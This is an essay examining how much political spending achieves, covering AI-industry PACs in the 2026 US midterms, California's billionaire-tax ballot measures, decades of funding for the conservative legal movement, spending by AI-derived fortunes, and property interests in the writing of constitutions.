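Comparing Leading the Future's win count with another group's doesn't show whose money had more effect, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and 8 who each have a 40 percent chance. It can expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. A committee that backs 17 candidates in even races can expect eight or nine, so 10 wins would, if anything, be a better result. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published the real ones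 for either group. To judge the spending, one would have to know how many of the winners would have lost without it.

Giving to a likely winner makes more sense as a way to get access later. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had hardly any record on AI, so an early backer might have some influence on their views. But this can fail too. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

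The clearest contest between the two networks was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future contributed $8 million toward defeating Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI regulation law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", but on these figures his allies outspent them. One race cannot show why he lost. The attacks may have worked better than the praise, or voters may have liked another candidate more. A win for the side that spent more would not have shown that money decides elections either.

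Although it won, Leading the Future also lost further funding from two donors. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would give no more. The campaign against Bores had also mobilized supporters of AI safety. If Leading the Future meant to warn other politicians away from regulating AI, it did not deter all of them. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had led work on AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

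In the general election, large sums often did not visibly help the candidates they supported. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million defending Senator Darline Graham's seat in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points, and she lost too. It was a strong year for Democrats everywhere, and two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. Republicans might have lost by more without the money, but the results fit Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero fairly well.

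### California's billionaire tax

The same month, Californians voted on two propositions about taxing wealth. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and some retirement assets, according to CBS News. A healthcare workers' union proposed it and expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. Billionaires funded Proposition 42, a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would ban new taxes on financial assets.

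Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. Proposition 42 passed by a smaller margin, leading by 2.6 points with an estimated 96 percent of votes counted when the Associated Press called it, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*.

News organizations reported several totals for the money on the billionaires' side, mostly measuring different things. CBS News reported that Building a Better California, a committee founded by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, had raised over $250 million by October 28. An Associated Press report carried by the Florida television station WFTV gave more than $333 million for one committee, almost certainly the same one at a later date. Jefferson Public Radio counted $378.4 million from all ultra-wealthy opponents, including $102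 million from Brin. The Hindustan Times figure of "nearly $400 million" covers the whole effort to defeat the tax, including rival ballot measures. These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million. The $333 million total is about ten times that and the $378.4 million total about eleven times, which agrees with the ten-to-one ratio in the Associated Press report.

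Spending $378 million to oppose the tax was a sensible investment even if advertising persuades few people. A Stanford University study cited by CBS News estimated that the tax would raise only about $30 billion. At that figure, the spending was worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeat by at least about 1.3 percentage points. At the union's figure of $100 billion, 0.4 points would have been enough.

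Whether the money decided the result is harder to say. Proposition 40 would have passed if about one in 19 no voters had voted yes, and a ten-to-one financial advantage could plausibly have moved that many. The money also hurt the other side before the campaign began. The rival measures forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures, Hindustan Times reported, leaving it little to answer advertisements claiming that the tax was a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

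But Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax early and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates opposed it too, while the state Democratic Party and the state labor federation supported it. John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California who studies direct democracy, told Jefferson Public Radio that money does not change people's votes on core issues such as abortion but can exploit uncertainty. He said people start to listen to the other side's case when their own side is arguing among itself. A poll shortly before the vote fits this account. Asked to choose, 45 percent of voters preferred taxing billionaires more to fund public services and 35 percent preferred keeping them in the state, but only 46 percent, short of a majority, favored Proposition 40.

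WFTV noted that Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million and that Colorado's adopted a graduated tax with a top rate of 8.4 percent. Spending on both measures was far lower than in California, so taxes on the rich may pass when the rich do not spend to stop them. Voters may also accept taxes on income more easily than taxes on assets, since Californians extended their own higher rates on large incomes in the same election. The billionaires' money was not always enough to pass a measure, since they also funded Proposition 41, another rival measure, which failed before the same voters who passed Proposition 42.

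My reading of this evidence would be too tidy if it treated Newsom and the money as unrelated causes.

Newsom mainly argued that wealthy residents would leave and the state would lose their income taxes, and some had already left. The Stanford study estimated that the departure of billionaires including Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel had put about $540 billion, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth, outside the tax. California relies heavily on income tax from the rich, so they can sway a governor by threatening to leave, without donating anything. Other economists, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, supported the tax. They replied that venture funding in California had grown since the proposal appeared, and that billionaires' state income tax between 2019 and 2025 equaled only 1.6 percent of their gains in wealth.

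If the Stanford count is right, Brin gave $102 million to defeat a tax he had probably already escaped. He may have feared that other states would copy it, or he may have thought it was a bad law. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and is worth about $200 billion, supported the tax, so billionaires do not always take political positions that protect their wealth.

### Access, agenda and blocking

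Access is the best-documented thing that money buys, because Kalla and Broockman could test it in a randomized experiment. Money can also put a question on the agenda, even when it doesn't come from billionaires. The union's $33.5 million was enough to start a statewide debate about taxing billionaires and to bring the tax within three points of a majority. The billionaires' signature drives then put a ban on such taxes before the same voters.

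Money is most useful for blocking changes in law. A federal AI law has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future told NDTV Profit it would need 60 votes in the Senate. An opponent only has to stop it at one of these stages. Opponents of a ballot measure only have to make voters doubtful enough to leave things as they are. Spending is a much less reliable way to elect a particular candidate in a general election, keep a successful candidate loyal, or change what people value.

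An owner who mainly wants to keep what they have therefore gets more from political spending than one who wants the world to adopt a new idea. But owners who block a measure may have to defend that result later. The legislature cannot override Proposition 42, which makes it more durable than an ordinary law, but voters can remove it with another constitutional amendment. The head of the healthcare union has already suggested a new wealth tax measure for 2028, so the billionaires may have to pay for the whole campaign again.

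## Funding think tanks and legal movements over decades

Campaigning in the last weeks before a vote seldom changes what people believe, so some donors instead pay scholars and lawyers for decades. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason for this in 1949, when he argued that intellectuals' current views would eventually govern politics.

Donors usually fund scholars first, because judges and legislators more readily adopt an argument backed by books and professors. The scholars teach students, and sometimes people who already hold office. Societies and conferences keep the former students in touch as they become clerks, officials and judges. Think tanks turn the ideas into draft bills, legal briefs and lists of people to appoint, so that a sympathetic politician has proposals and candidates ready. Donors and the groups they fund then wait for an election, a crisis or a vacancy that lets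 such a politician act. This wait can last longer than all the earlier stages, and donors can do little to shorten it.

### The conservative legal movement

*The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, traces the history of the best-known American example. It draws on the internal papers of several of the groups involved, according to its publisher, Princeton University Press. In a summary of the book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, conservatives learned in the 1970s that winning elections did not easily reverse liberal achievements, especially in law. For example, three of Richard Nixon's four Supreme Court appointees joined the majority in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion.

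John M. Olin, who made his money in chemicals and ammunition, endowed a foundation that spent tens of millions of dollars on law and economics programs at Chicago, Yale, Harvard and other universities. Law and economics analyzes legal rules by their costs and the incentives they create. In an accident case, for example, a judge might ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a $50,000 guardrail would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $10 million accident, the expected harm was $100,000, and the owner was careless not to build it.

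Economic reasoning is not inherently conservative, so a dean who would have refused money for a chair in conservative thought could accept money for one in economics. But many scholars in the field used this reasoning to criticize environmental rules and union protections.

The foundation and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, also paid for one- and two-year law school posts for conservatives and moderates who wanted to become professors. The idea seems to have come from young scholars rather than the donors. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, who had spent a year as a research fellow at Columbia, recalls suggesting it to Eugene Meyer, the Society's head. Another scholar had independently made the same suggestion.

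Law students at Yale and the University of Chicago started the Federalist Society in 1982. Philanthropy Daily, drawing on Teles, notes that its founders wanted to avoid factions and chose not to focus on partisan issues. This allowed both libertarians and religious conservatives to belong despite their many disagreements. As members rose in the profession, the Society became useful to presidents who wanted to know the views of candidates for judgeships. Leonard Leo, its co-chairman, advised Donald Trump on his Supreme Court nominees, according to CNN. In 2022, forty years after the Society's founding, all three justices Trump appointed in his first term voted to overturn *Roe*.

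The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, prepared more than a thousand pages of proposals for Ronald Reagan's incoming administration. It published a new set before the 2024 election as part of Project 2025.

The largest gift came in 2021, when Barre Seid, a Chicago electronics manufacturer of about 90, gave $1.6 billion to the Marble Freedom Trust, a new group that Leo runs. Perez, Kroll and Elliott (2022), in *Inside The Right's Historic Billion-Dollar Dark Money Transfer*, called it the largest known donation to a political advocacy group in American history. Seid donated his company, Tripp Lite, before it was sold. According to their reporting, as quoted on Democracy Now!, this avoided up to $400 million in income tax compared with selling the company and donating the cash. The trust passed more than $200 million to other conservative groups in a single year, CNN reported.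 At that rate, its money would last about seven more years even without investment returns.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

The strongest evidence that this funding changed the law concerns a course for federal judges that the law professor Henry Manne founded in 1976. Foundations and corporations paid for judges to spend two weeks at a beachside hotel, where they could bring their families and attend lectures by economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Early on, Manne asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing antitrust law, and all eleven sent the money. By 1990, about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

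*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares judges who attended Manne's economics course only with each other, because judges who want economics lessons probably differ from judges who don't. Manne admitted applicants in the order they applied, and for about a decade he had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for a later session for reasons that had little to do with their opinions. The paper measures how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to judges on the same court in the same year who went earlier or later. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so these judges faced similar cases.

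After the course, appeals judges voted against federal labor and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. They also used more economic language in their opinions, though this effect faded. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send convicted defendants to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes and about 4 points for drug crimes, though the increase for drug crimes could have been due to chance. It may have been smaller because instructors such as Friedman wanted to legalize drugs.

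Ash and colleagues also examined a smaller set of appeals that other researchers had coded by hand as liberal or conservative. On their most cautious estimate, the course raised conservative voting in economic cases by 5 percentage points. Because 46 percent of these votes were already conservative, the course changed about 9 percent of the remaining votes (0.05/0.54). Other economists have estimated a similar rate, 11.6 percent, for Fox News's effect on Republican voting. With 40 percent of appeals judges attending, the course would have raised conservative voting by 2 percentage points overall (0.05 × 0.4), a tenth of the 20-point rise between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

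The largest estimate from the same cases is 30 points, which would mean two weeks of lectures caused 60 percent of the rise. That is hard to believe. The 10 percent figure is more plausible, but it comes from choosing the low end of a very wide range.

The result on regulatory agencies may partly reflect the course attracting judges who were becoming more conservative anyway. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. This earlier shift disappears in other versions, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot rule this explanation out. Their design also can't measure lasting effects, because judges who had not yet attended would soon do so and catch up. In a 2022 draft, they claimed that judges who merely sat with a trained colleague also picked up the ideas, but in the accepted version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of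 Economics* in 2026, they found little evidence of this.

The corporate sponsors of Manne's economics course for judges got somewhat different results from the ones they paid for. Manne had promoted the course on antitrust, but Ash and colleagues had only about 100 usable antitrust cases and found mostly noise. They found clearer effects on cases about labor and environmental rules, which businesses also disliked, and on prison sentences, which the course hardly covered. The course taught a general way of thinking, which judges could apply to other kinds of cases.

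### A liberal model and a conservative failure

Conservatives were partly copying the Ford Foundation, which the family behind Ford Motor Company had endowed. From the late 1960s, the foundation funded organizations that sued governments and companies on behalf of people who seldom had lawyers, including the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, founded in 1968, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, founded in 1970. It also funded law school clinics, in which students handled cases for poor clients.

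The public interest law firms that the Ford Foundation supported benefited from conditions it hadn't funded. Congress was passing environmental and civil rights laws that gave citizens grounds to sue, many federal judges were receptive, and able graduates wanted the jobs. When the tax authorities threatened the new firms' charitable status in 1970, an outcry made them back down within weeks. Several of the groups outlived Ford's support because they had gained members and other donors.

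Businesses responded with their own public interest law firms. The Pacific Legal Foundation opened in California in 1973, and a network of regional firms followed. Teles distinguishes two generations of these firms and judged the first largely a failure, according to the Claremont Review of Books. Local companies supplied most of the money and wanted help with their own disputes, which made it hard for the firms to challenge subsidies their donors received. The firms often filed briefs in other people's cases instead of choosing cases that would gradually build up a body of law, and the best young lawyers saw them as mouthpieces for business.

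The Institute for Justice, founded in 1991, belongs to the second generation. It represented hair braiders who needed a license to work and homeowners whose city wanted their land. Its founders shared many of the older firms' views on property and regulation, but they had clients the public liked and a national plan for choosing cases.

The Pacific Legal Foundation is an awkward example of failure, though, because it survived and in 2023 won *Sackett v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court sharply narrowed federal protection of wetlands. Assessments of the whole movement have also become more favorable. The Cato Institute's summary of Teles's book described the conservative challenge as only partially successful. Citron (2008) began his review, *The Successes and Failures of Political Conservatism in Legal Academia and Practice*, by noting a debate about whether conservatism had exhausted itself.

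### Whether the money came first

The review *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* draws on Teles to argue that legal change requires trained advocates, law firms and judges as well as demand from voters. Money can help provide them, for example by paying lawyers' salaries. In the 1970s there were many conservative voters but few conservative law professors, so a modest grant could make a visible difference.

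But money doesn't explain why conservatives did better than their rivals. Peter Levine, in *Steve Teles’ The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, points out that liberal legal scholarship, advocacy and teaching had far more funding, especially counting the salaries of liberal law professors. Conservatives also made many mistakes and backed ideas that contradicted each other. Levine credits part of their success to what Teles calls spread betting, which means making small grants to many people and expecting most to fail.

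When a foundation funds many groups, the successes look cheaper than they were. Suppose it makes 100 grants of $200,000 and four of the groups become influential. Looking only at those four suggests a cost of $200,000 per influential group, but with the failures included the cost is $5 million. Even that figure leaves out foundations whose grants all failed, and few people write histories of those. Nobody knows how many patient donors have backed movements that went nowhere, so the conservative legal movement is a poor guide to the next movement's odds.

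The timing of the gifts also suggests that money often followed success. Seid gave his $1.6 billion after conservatives had secured a six-to-three majority on the Supreme Court, so the gift cannot have caused that majority. Leo's record presumably helped attract him. The early grants came before the victories, but they may have gone to people who would have done well anyway. Teles wrote that it was hard to separate the effect of the Olin fellowships from that of law schools' growing willingness to hire conservatives.

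A similar doubt applies to Manne's course. When Ash and colleagues expand the comparison to include judges who never took the course, its effect on economic language is no longer significant. Those judges were picking up the language faster, from other sources. The course probably sped up the adoption of ideas that were already spreading, which helps a sponsor but is much less than creating a movement.

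Money and able people also cannot produce a Supreme Court vacancy. Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and the Senate kept his seat empty until after an election decided by about 78,000 votes in three states. Had those votes gone the other way, a Democratic president would have filled the seat, *Roe* would probably have survived, and the Olin Foundation would look like one of many donors that funded conferences and professorships. Preparation still mattered, because the movement had candidates ready when the seat opened. But liberal journals in 2015, including *The New York Review of Books*, contained little sign that the movement's wait was nearly over.

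Patience and talent seem to me the parts of building a movement that a donor comes closest to controlling. According to Philanthropy Daily, Richard Larry at the Scaife Foundation, Michael Joyce at Bradley and James Piereson at Olin each ran their foundations' giving for many years and introduced grantees to one another as well as funding them. Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, named two of the ingredients in the title of his contribution to a 2009 Crooked Timber seminar on Teles's book, "Political Entrepreneurs and Lunatics with Money".

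### People who change their minds

Donors who fund ideas over decades rely on other people's convictions, which they cannot control. Ruth Bader Ginsburg attended Manne's course, thanked him warmly for it and became one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals. Richard Posner did as much as anyone to establish law and economics, but after the 2008 financial crisis he wrote a book arguing that deregulation had gone too far.

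Judges with life tenure are valuable to a movement because they are hard to remove, but that also means nobody can make them obey. In May 2025, after a trade court ruled against his tariffs, Trump called Leonard Leo a "sleazebag" and complained about the Federalist Society's advice on judges, though the judges kept their jobs.

The organizers who connect donors to advocates also have their own interests. ProPublica found from tax records that nonprofits aligned with Leo had paid millions of dollars to for-profit businesses connected to him. These payments may buy real services, but a 90-year-old donor is poorly placed to check whether they do. As long as the advocates are human, a donor needs people who already partly agree and has to hope that they continue to.

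### AI fortunes

The people and institutions that AI has made rich now have far more to spend than Olin or Seid. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing. That is about a hundred times Seid's gift, and nearly all of it is OpenAI equity or rights to more.

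The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its assets. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost.

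Little of this giving resembles Olin's so far. The OpenAI Foundation lists its priorities as curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and supporting civil society. In October 2026 it announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, including arts groups and local news organizations (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The grants average about $307,000, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. Grants like these may earn goodwill, but they don't train people in a particular doctrine.

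The resilience program could have more influence on policy because it helps decide which researchers have jobs and publications when a government asks for advice. Paul Christiano, whose 2014 essay asked how far control of resources might persist after human-level AI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. The foundation has a conflict of interest, since any regulation that lowers OpenAI's value shrinks the foundation's endowment. Grantees who oppose regulation will have trouble convincing others that this conflict played no part in their funding.

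Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Much of this may go to causes unrelated to politics. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have together committed $200 million to programs that use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for work such as screening vaccine candidates and supporting farmers, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). But if employees gave $10 billion and only 1 percent went to policy, that $100 million would exceed the $80 million that Public First Action had raised for the midterms.

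*Observer* also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Moskovitz's money has also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical training in congressional offices and federal agencies. *Politico* reported on this network in 2023, and critics saw it as a billionaire's way of writing AI law. Horizon's fellowships are the closest equivalent in AI policy to Olin's, except that the fellows start out working alongside the people who draft bills. Total funding for AI policy groups is hard to establish, partly because many advocacy groups do not have to name their donors.

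Donors sometimes change their minds about the ideas they fund. Sam Altman helped raise $60 million for a study of unconditional cash, including $14 million of his own. For three years, about a third of its 3,000 lower-income participants received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. The first results, in 2024, showed that people spent much of the money on essentials and felt freer to make choices about work and housing, though cash alone did not fix problems such as chronic illness. By April 2026, Altman said he no longer believed in a universal basic income as strongly as he once had. He had already suggested giving everyone a share of compute, the chips and data centers that run AI.

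Donors who expect the transition within ten years cannot repeat what Olin did, because a law student who graduates in 2027 will rarely be a senior judge by 2037. They are therefore starting with the later steps, funding congressional staff, model bills and candidates. They can draw on some public demand, since most voters in the 2026 exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good. But Ash and colleagues suspect that economics persuaded judges partly because its teachers had academic reputations to protect. A policy institute that opened last year with money from an AI company has not had time to build an academic reputation.

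## Property owners at the writing of constitutions

Donors who are short of time might look for a moment when a few people write rules that later generations will find hard to change. The usual example is the writing of a constitution, where money may buy more influence than anywhere else in politics.

Much of the advantage of influencing a constitution comes from how long its rules last. Suppose a company spends enough to raise the chance of a favorable rule by one percentage point, and the rule is worth $100 million a year to it. If the rule is an ordinary law that legislators have a 10 percent chance of repealing each year, it lasts about ten years on average, and the spending is worth $10 million. If the rule is in a constitution and has a 1 percent chance of removal each year, it lasts about a hundred years, and the same spending is worth $100 million, ignoring any discount for later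 gains. A convention also has far fewer members than an electorate, and when the rules are new, few people have organized to defend particular ones. But the company's rivals have the same incentive to spend, and their spending may cancel out its own.

### The framers' investments

The historian Charles Beard argued in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) that the men who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 designed it to protect their own kind of property. He called this "personalty", which Teaching American History defines as money, public securities, manufactures, and trade and shipping. He contrasted it with "realty", which included the land of small farmers, many of them in debt. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then united the states, Congress could not levy taxes to pay its bondholders, and several states had printed paper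 money or made it harder for creditors to collect. The Constitution let Congress tax, and Article I, Section 10 stopped the states from issuing paper money or interfering with contracts. Beard went through Treasury records and concluded that at least five-sixths of the delegates stood to gain personally.

The book was a scandal at first. Seattle banned it from high school libraries, according to *To Form a More Perfect Union*, the economist Russell Sobel's (2004) review of a later book on the same question. But historians generally accepted its argument until the 1950s, when two of them rebutted it in detail.

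Robert Brown's *Charles Beard and the Constitution* (1956) objected that Beard's Treasury records dated from after the convention, so a delegate listed as a bondholder may have bought his bonds later. Brown also thought that most white men owned enough land to vote, in which case the low turnout over ratification reflected indifference more than exclusion. Forrest McDonald, in *We the People* (1958), reconstructed the finances of the delegates and of the members of the state ratifying conventions. He found that land was the most valuable property of most delegates, and that owners of personalty were on both sides of the ratification debate.

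Some delegates do not fit Beard's account. George Mason was one of the largest creditors at the convention and Elbridge Gerry one of the biggest bondholders, and both opposed the Constitution, as the historian Woody Holton noted in Commonplace in 2002. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of its most enthusiastic supporters, owned almost no personalty.

A few cases cannot settle whether property made a difference on average. In *Economic Interests and the American Constitution*, the economists McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1984) therefore offered what they called the first rigorous statistical test. The convention recorded votes by state, so they had to infer how each delegate voted. They then estimated how much a characteristic such as owning slaves changed a delegate's chance of voting yes, holding his other characteristics constant. In *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific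 Issues*, McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1986) found that delegates who owned slaves, or represented people who did, were more likely to oppose a national form of government.

McGuire's 2003 book found that delegates' debt holdings and the degree of commerce in their home areas also predicted their votes. These interests mattered at the margin, alongside political philosophy, and affected particular clauses more than the overall design.

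Later work has mostly supported the marginal effect of economic interests on delegates' votes but rejected the idea that wealthy men voted as a united bloc. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, pointed out that all the statistical studies had used the same 16 votes. After excluding absent delegates and inferring the votes again, they found that delegates' own interests still mattered, but their constituents' interests mattered less than others had claimed. Heckelman and Dougherty (2010), in *Personalty interests at the Constitutional Convention*, found that owners of personalty did not vote together even on currency and debt, which Beard had considered their main issues.

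The largest dataset, in *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2013), covers more than 600 votes. A 2011 blog post by the law professor Josh Blackman, *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, includes what seems to be the abstract of an earlier draft. Among the factors that explain how nationalist a delegate was, the abstract lists his ownership of slaves and of private bank securities, his political experience, and how fully his state had paid what Congress asked of it.

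These tests all compare delegates with one another, and hardly any delegates were small farmers or craftsmen. If wealth decided who went to Philadelphia, nearly all the delegates shared the resulting bias, so comparing them cannot detect it. Similarly, the surveys used in research on the affluent and public policy included too few of the superrich to study.

Holton thinks Beard's best evidence was the framers' own words, which his critics ignored. Hamilton told George Washington that the clause restraining the states counted in the Constitution's favor, because legislatures had meddled too often in private contracts. But Holton also lists supporters who owned no bonds. Taxpayers in states without ports expected a federal tariff to lower their own taxes. Madison wanted to borrow, and Thomas Jefferson had found that nobody in Paris would lend to a Virginian because Virginia's courts habitually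 protected debtors. Creditors got much of what they wanted in 1787 partly because people who were not creditors wanted it too, so creditors' wealth explains less of the outcome.

### Who attended, who drafted and who ratified

State legislatures chose the delegates, and most states had property requirements for voting or holding office. Beard wrote a chapter on these requirements. About 55 men attended the convention at some point, and 39 signed the Constitution.

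The Virginia delegates arrived with a plan, largely Madison's, for a new national government. Congress had called the convention only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but the delegates spent their first weeks debating Virginia's plan. Madison's advantage came from months of reading rather than from wealth. But donors can pay for such preparation, as the Heritage Foundation's donors did two centuries later when it drew up proposals for Ronald Reagan.

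Near the end of the Constitutional Convention, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania did most of the writing for the small committee that polished the text. He had pressed for strong protection of private property and had denounced slavery more fiercely than any other delegate, according to *The Case of the Dishonest Scrivener*. In 1798 Congressman Albert Gallatin accused Morris of changing a comma to a semicolon in the clause on taxes and the general welfare. The semicolon would have turned providing for the general welfare from a purpose for which Congress may tax into a separate and very broad power. Gallatin said another delegate noticed the change, and the final text has the comma.

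The delegates also chose who would approve their work. The Articles required the consent of all thirteen state legislatures, but the new text needed approval from only nine states, given through special conventions. This bypassed legislatures that had sided with debtors. Beard estimated that no more than one in six adult men voted for ratification. Opponents won a promise of amendments, which became the Bill of Rights. One of these requires the government to pay for private property it takes, although no state had asked for that.

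Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can now block a change. The thirteen least populous states have about 4 percent of the population. An owner who benefits from a clause needs allies in only thirteen state legislatures to protect it, and money is effective at blocking change. Californians, by contrast, can undo Proposition 42 by a simple majority vote.

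The clause on importing slaves shows how an economic interest could be written into the Constitution and then shielded from amendment. Slaveowners in Virginia and Maryland had more slaves than they used and sold them south, so a ban on imports would have benefited them by raising prices. Georgia and South Carolina were buyers and wanted imports to continue. The New England states sided with the buyers because of their shipping interests, according to Constituting America's *Seventh Lincoln-Douglas Debate*. The resulting bargain barred Congress from banning the trade before 1808, and the article on amendments barred changes to that clause until then.

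Slaveowners kept their other constitutional protections until they lost the Civil War. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth voided any claim to compensation, though slaves had been one of the largest kinds of property represented at the convention.

### Constitutions that departing rulers leave behind

Dictators about to give up power have more reason to use a constitution defensively than the American framers did, since the framers expected to live among the voters they had bound. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that roughly two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under constitutions written by the old regime. These constitutions protected the old elite through measures such as appointed senators, favorable electoral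 rules and loyal judges, and the democracies that inherited them redistributed less. Reform became more likely once the old rulers had died.

It is hard to know how much of this the constitutions caused. Rulers who can dictate a constitution as they leave power usually still have allies in the army and in business, and might have kept much of their position under any constitution.

Chile is the standard example. Augusto Pinochet's military government appointed a commission that began drafting a constitution soon after the 1973 coup, and in 1980 the government held a plebiscite on it with no electoral roll. The constitution strongly protected property, including private rights to water. It also provided for unelected senators and required large majorities to change important laws. A separate electoral law gave each district two seats, and a party list won both only if it got at least twice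 the votes of the next list, so a list with 34 percent of the vote could win as many seats as one with 66 percent.

Pinochet lost a vote on his rule in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990, but Chile's elected governments had to work within these limits. They removed the unelected senators in 2005 and replaced the electoral system in 2015. In 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected a left-wing replacement for the constitution, and in 2023, 56 percent rejected a conservative one. The 1980 text has survived in heavily amended form, partly because Chileans could not agree on another. Wealthy Chileans gained from it without needing to buy it, because they were allies of the army that imposed it.

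In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, the political scientist Ran Hirschl argues that established elites who expect to lose elections hand power to courts, whose judges tend to share their background and stay in office when governments change. South Africa's National Party resisted a bill of rights for decades, but came to support one once majority rule was coming. However, neither Canada's Charter of Rights nor New Zealand's Bill of Rights contains a right to property, so if business elites helped design those documents, they failed to get the clause they would most obviously want.

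South Africa's constitution has a property clause. Before the 1994 election, the parties agreed on principles that would bind the elected assembly, and a new court had to certify that the final text complied. Section 25 allows the state to take property only for a public purpose or in the public interest, which expressly includes land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", based on several factors that include market value and how the owner acquired the property. In 2021 a proposed amendment to allow expropriation without compensation got 204 votes in the National Assembly, short of the 267 it needed. One party opposed the amendment because it did not give the state custody of all the land.

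White South Africans still own most of the country's privately held farmland. In 2017, an official panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded that the compensation required by Section 25 of the constitution had not been the most serious obstacle to land reform. It found that corruption, the diversion of money to well-connected people and a lack of political will had done more to hold up reform. Section 25 also leaves room for change, since a 2025 law allows the state to pay nothing for expropriated property in some cases, without a constitutional amendment.

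### How long the terms last

India's 1950 constitution made property a fundamental right. Landlords used that right to challenge land reform in court, and within 18 months Parliament had amended the constitution to protect the reforms. After nearly three decades of further disputes, the Forty-fourth Amendment of 1978 removed property from the fundamental rights and left a weaker guarantee that the state would take it only by authority of law. An Indian amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each house and, for some subjects, the approval of half the states. Governments with large majorities have passed more than a hundred amendments.

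In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the constitutions that countries had adopted since 1789. Half had ended within about 19 years. If the risk were constant, a constitution would have a roughly 3.6 percent chance of ending each year, and about one in forty would last 100 years. A clause worth $100 million a year would then last about 28 years on average, so the company in the earlier example would get $28 million for its spending instead of $100 million. That is still nearly three times what it got from an ordinary law. Some clauses outlive their constitutions because the next drafters copy them, but others, like India's property right, are removed while the constitution is still in force.

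Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions last longer when more groups help write them and when they are easier to amend. A property owner who excludes rivals from the drafting gets better terms, but the constitution is less likely to last. Making it easier to amend helps it survive, but future majorities may then remove the owner's clause. The US Constitution is old despite being rigid and written by a narrow group, so it is a poor guide to how long a new one is likely to last.

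### A founding moment for AI

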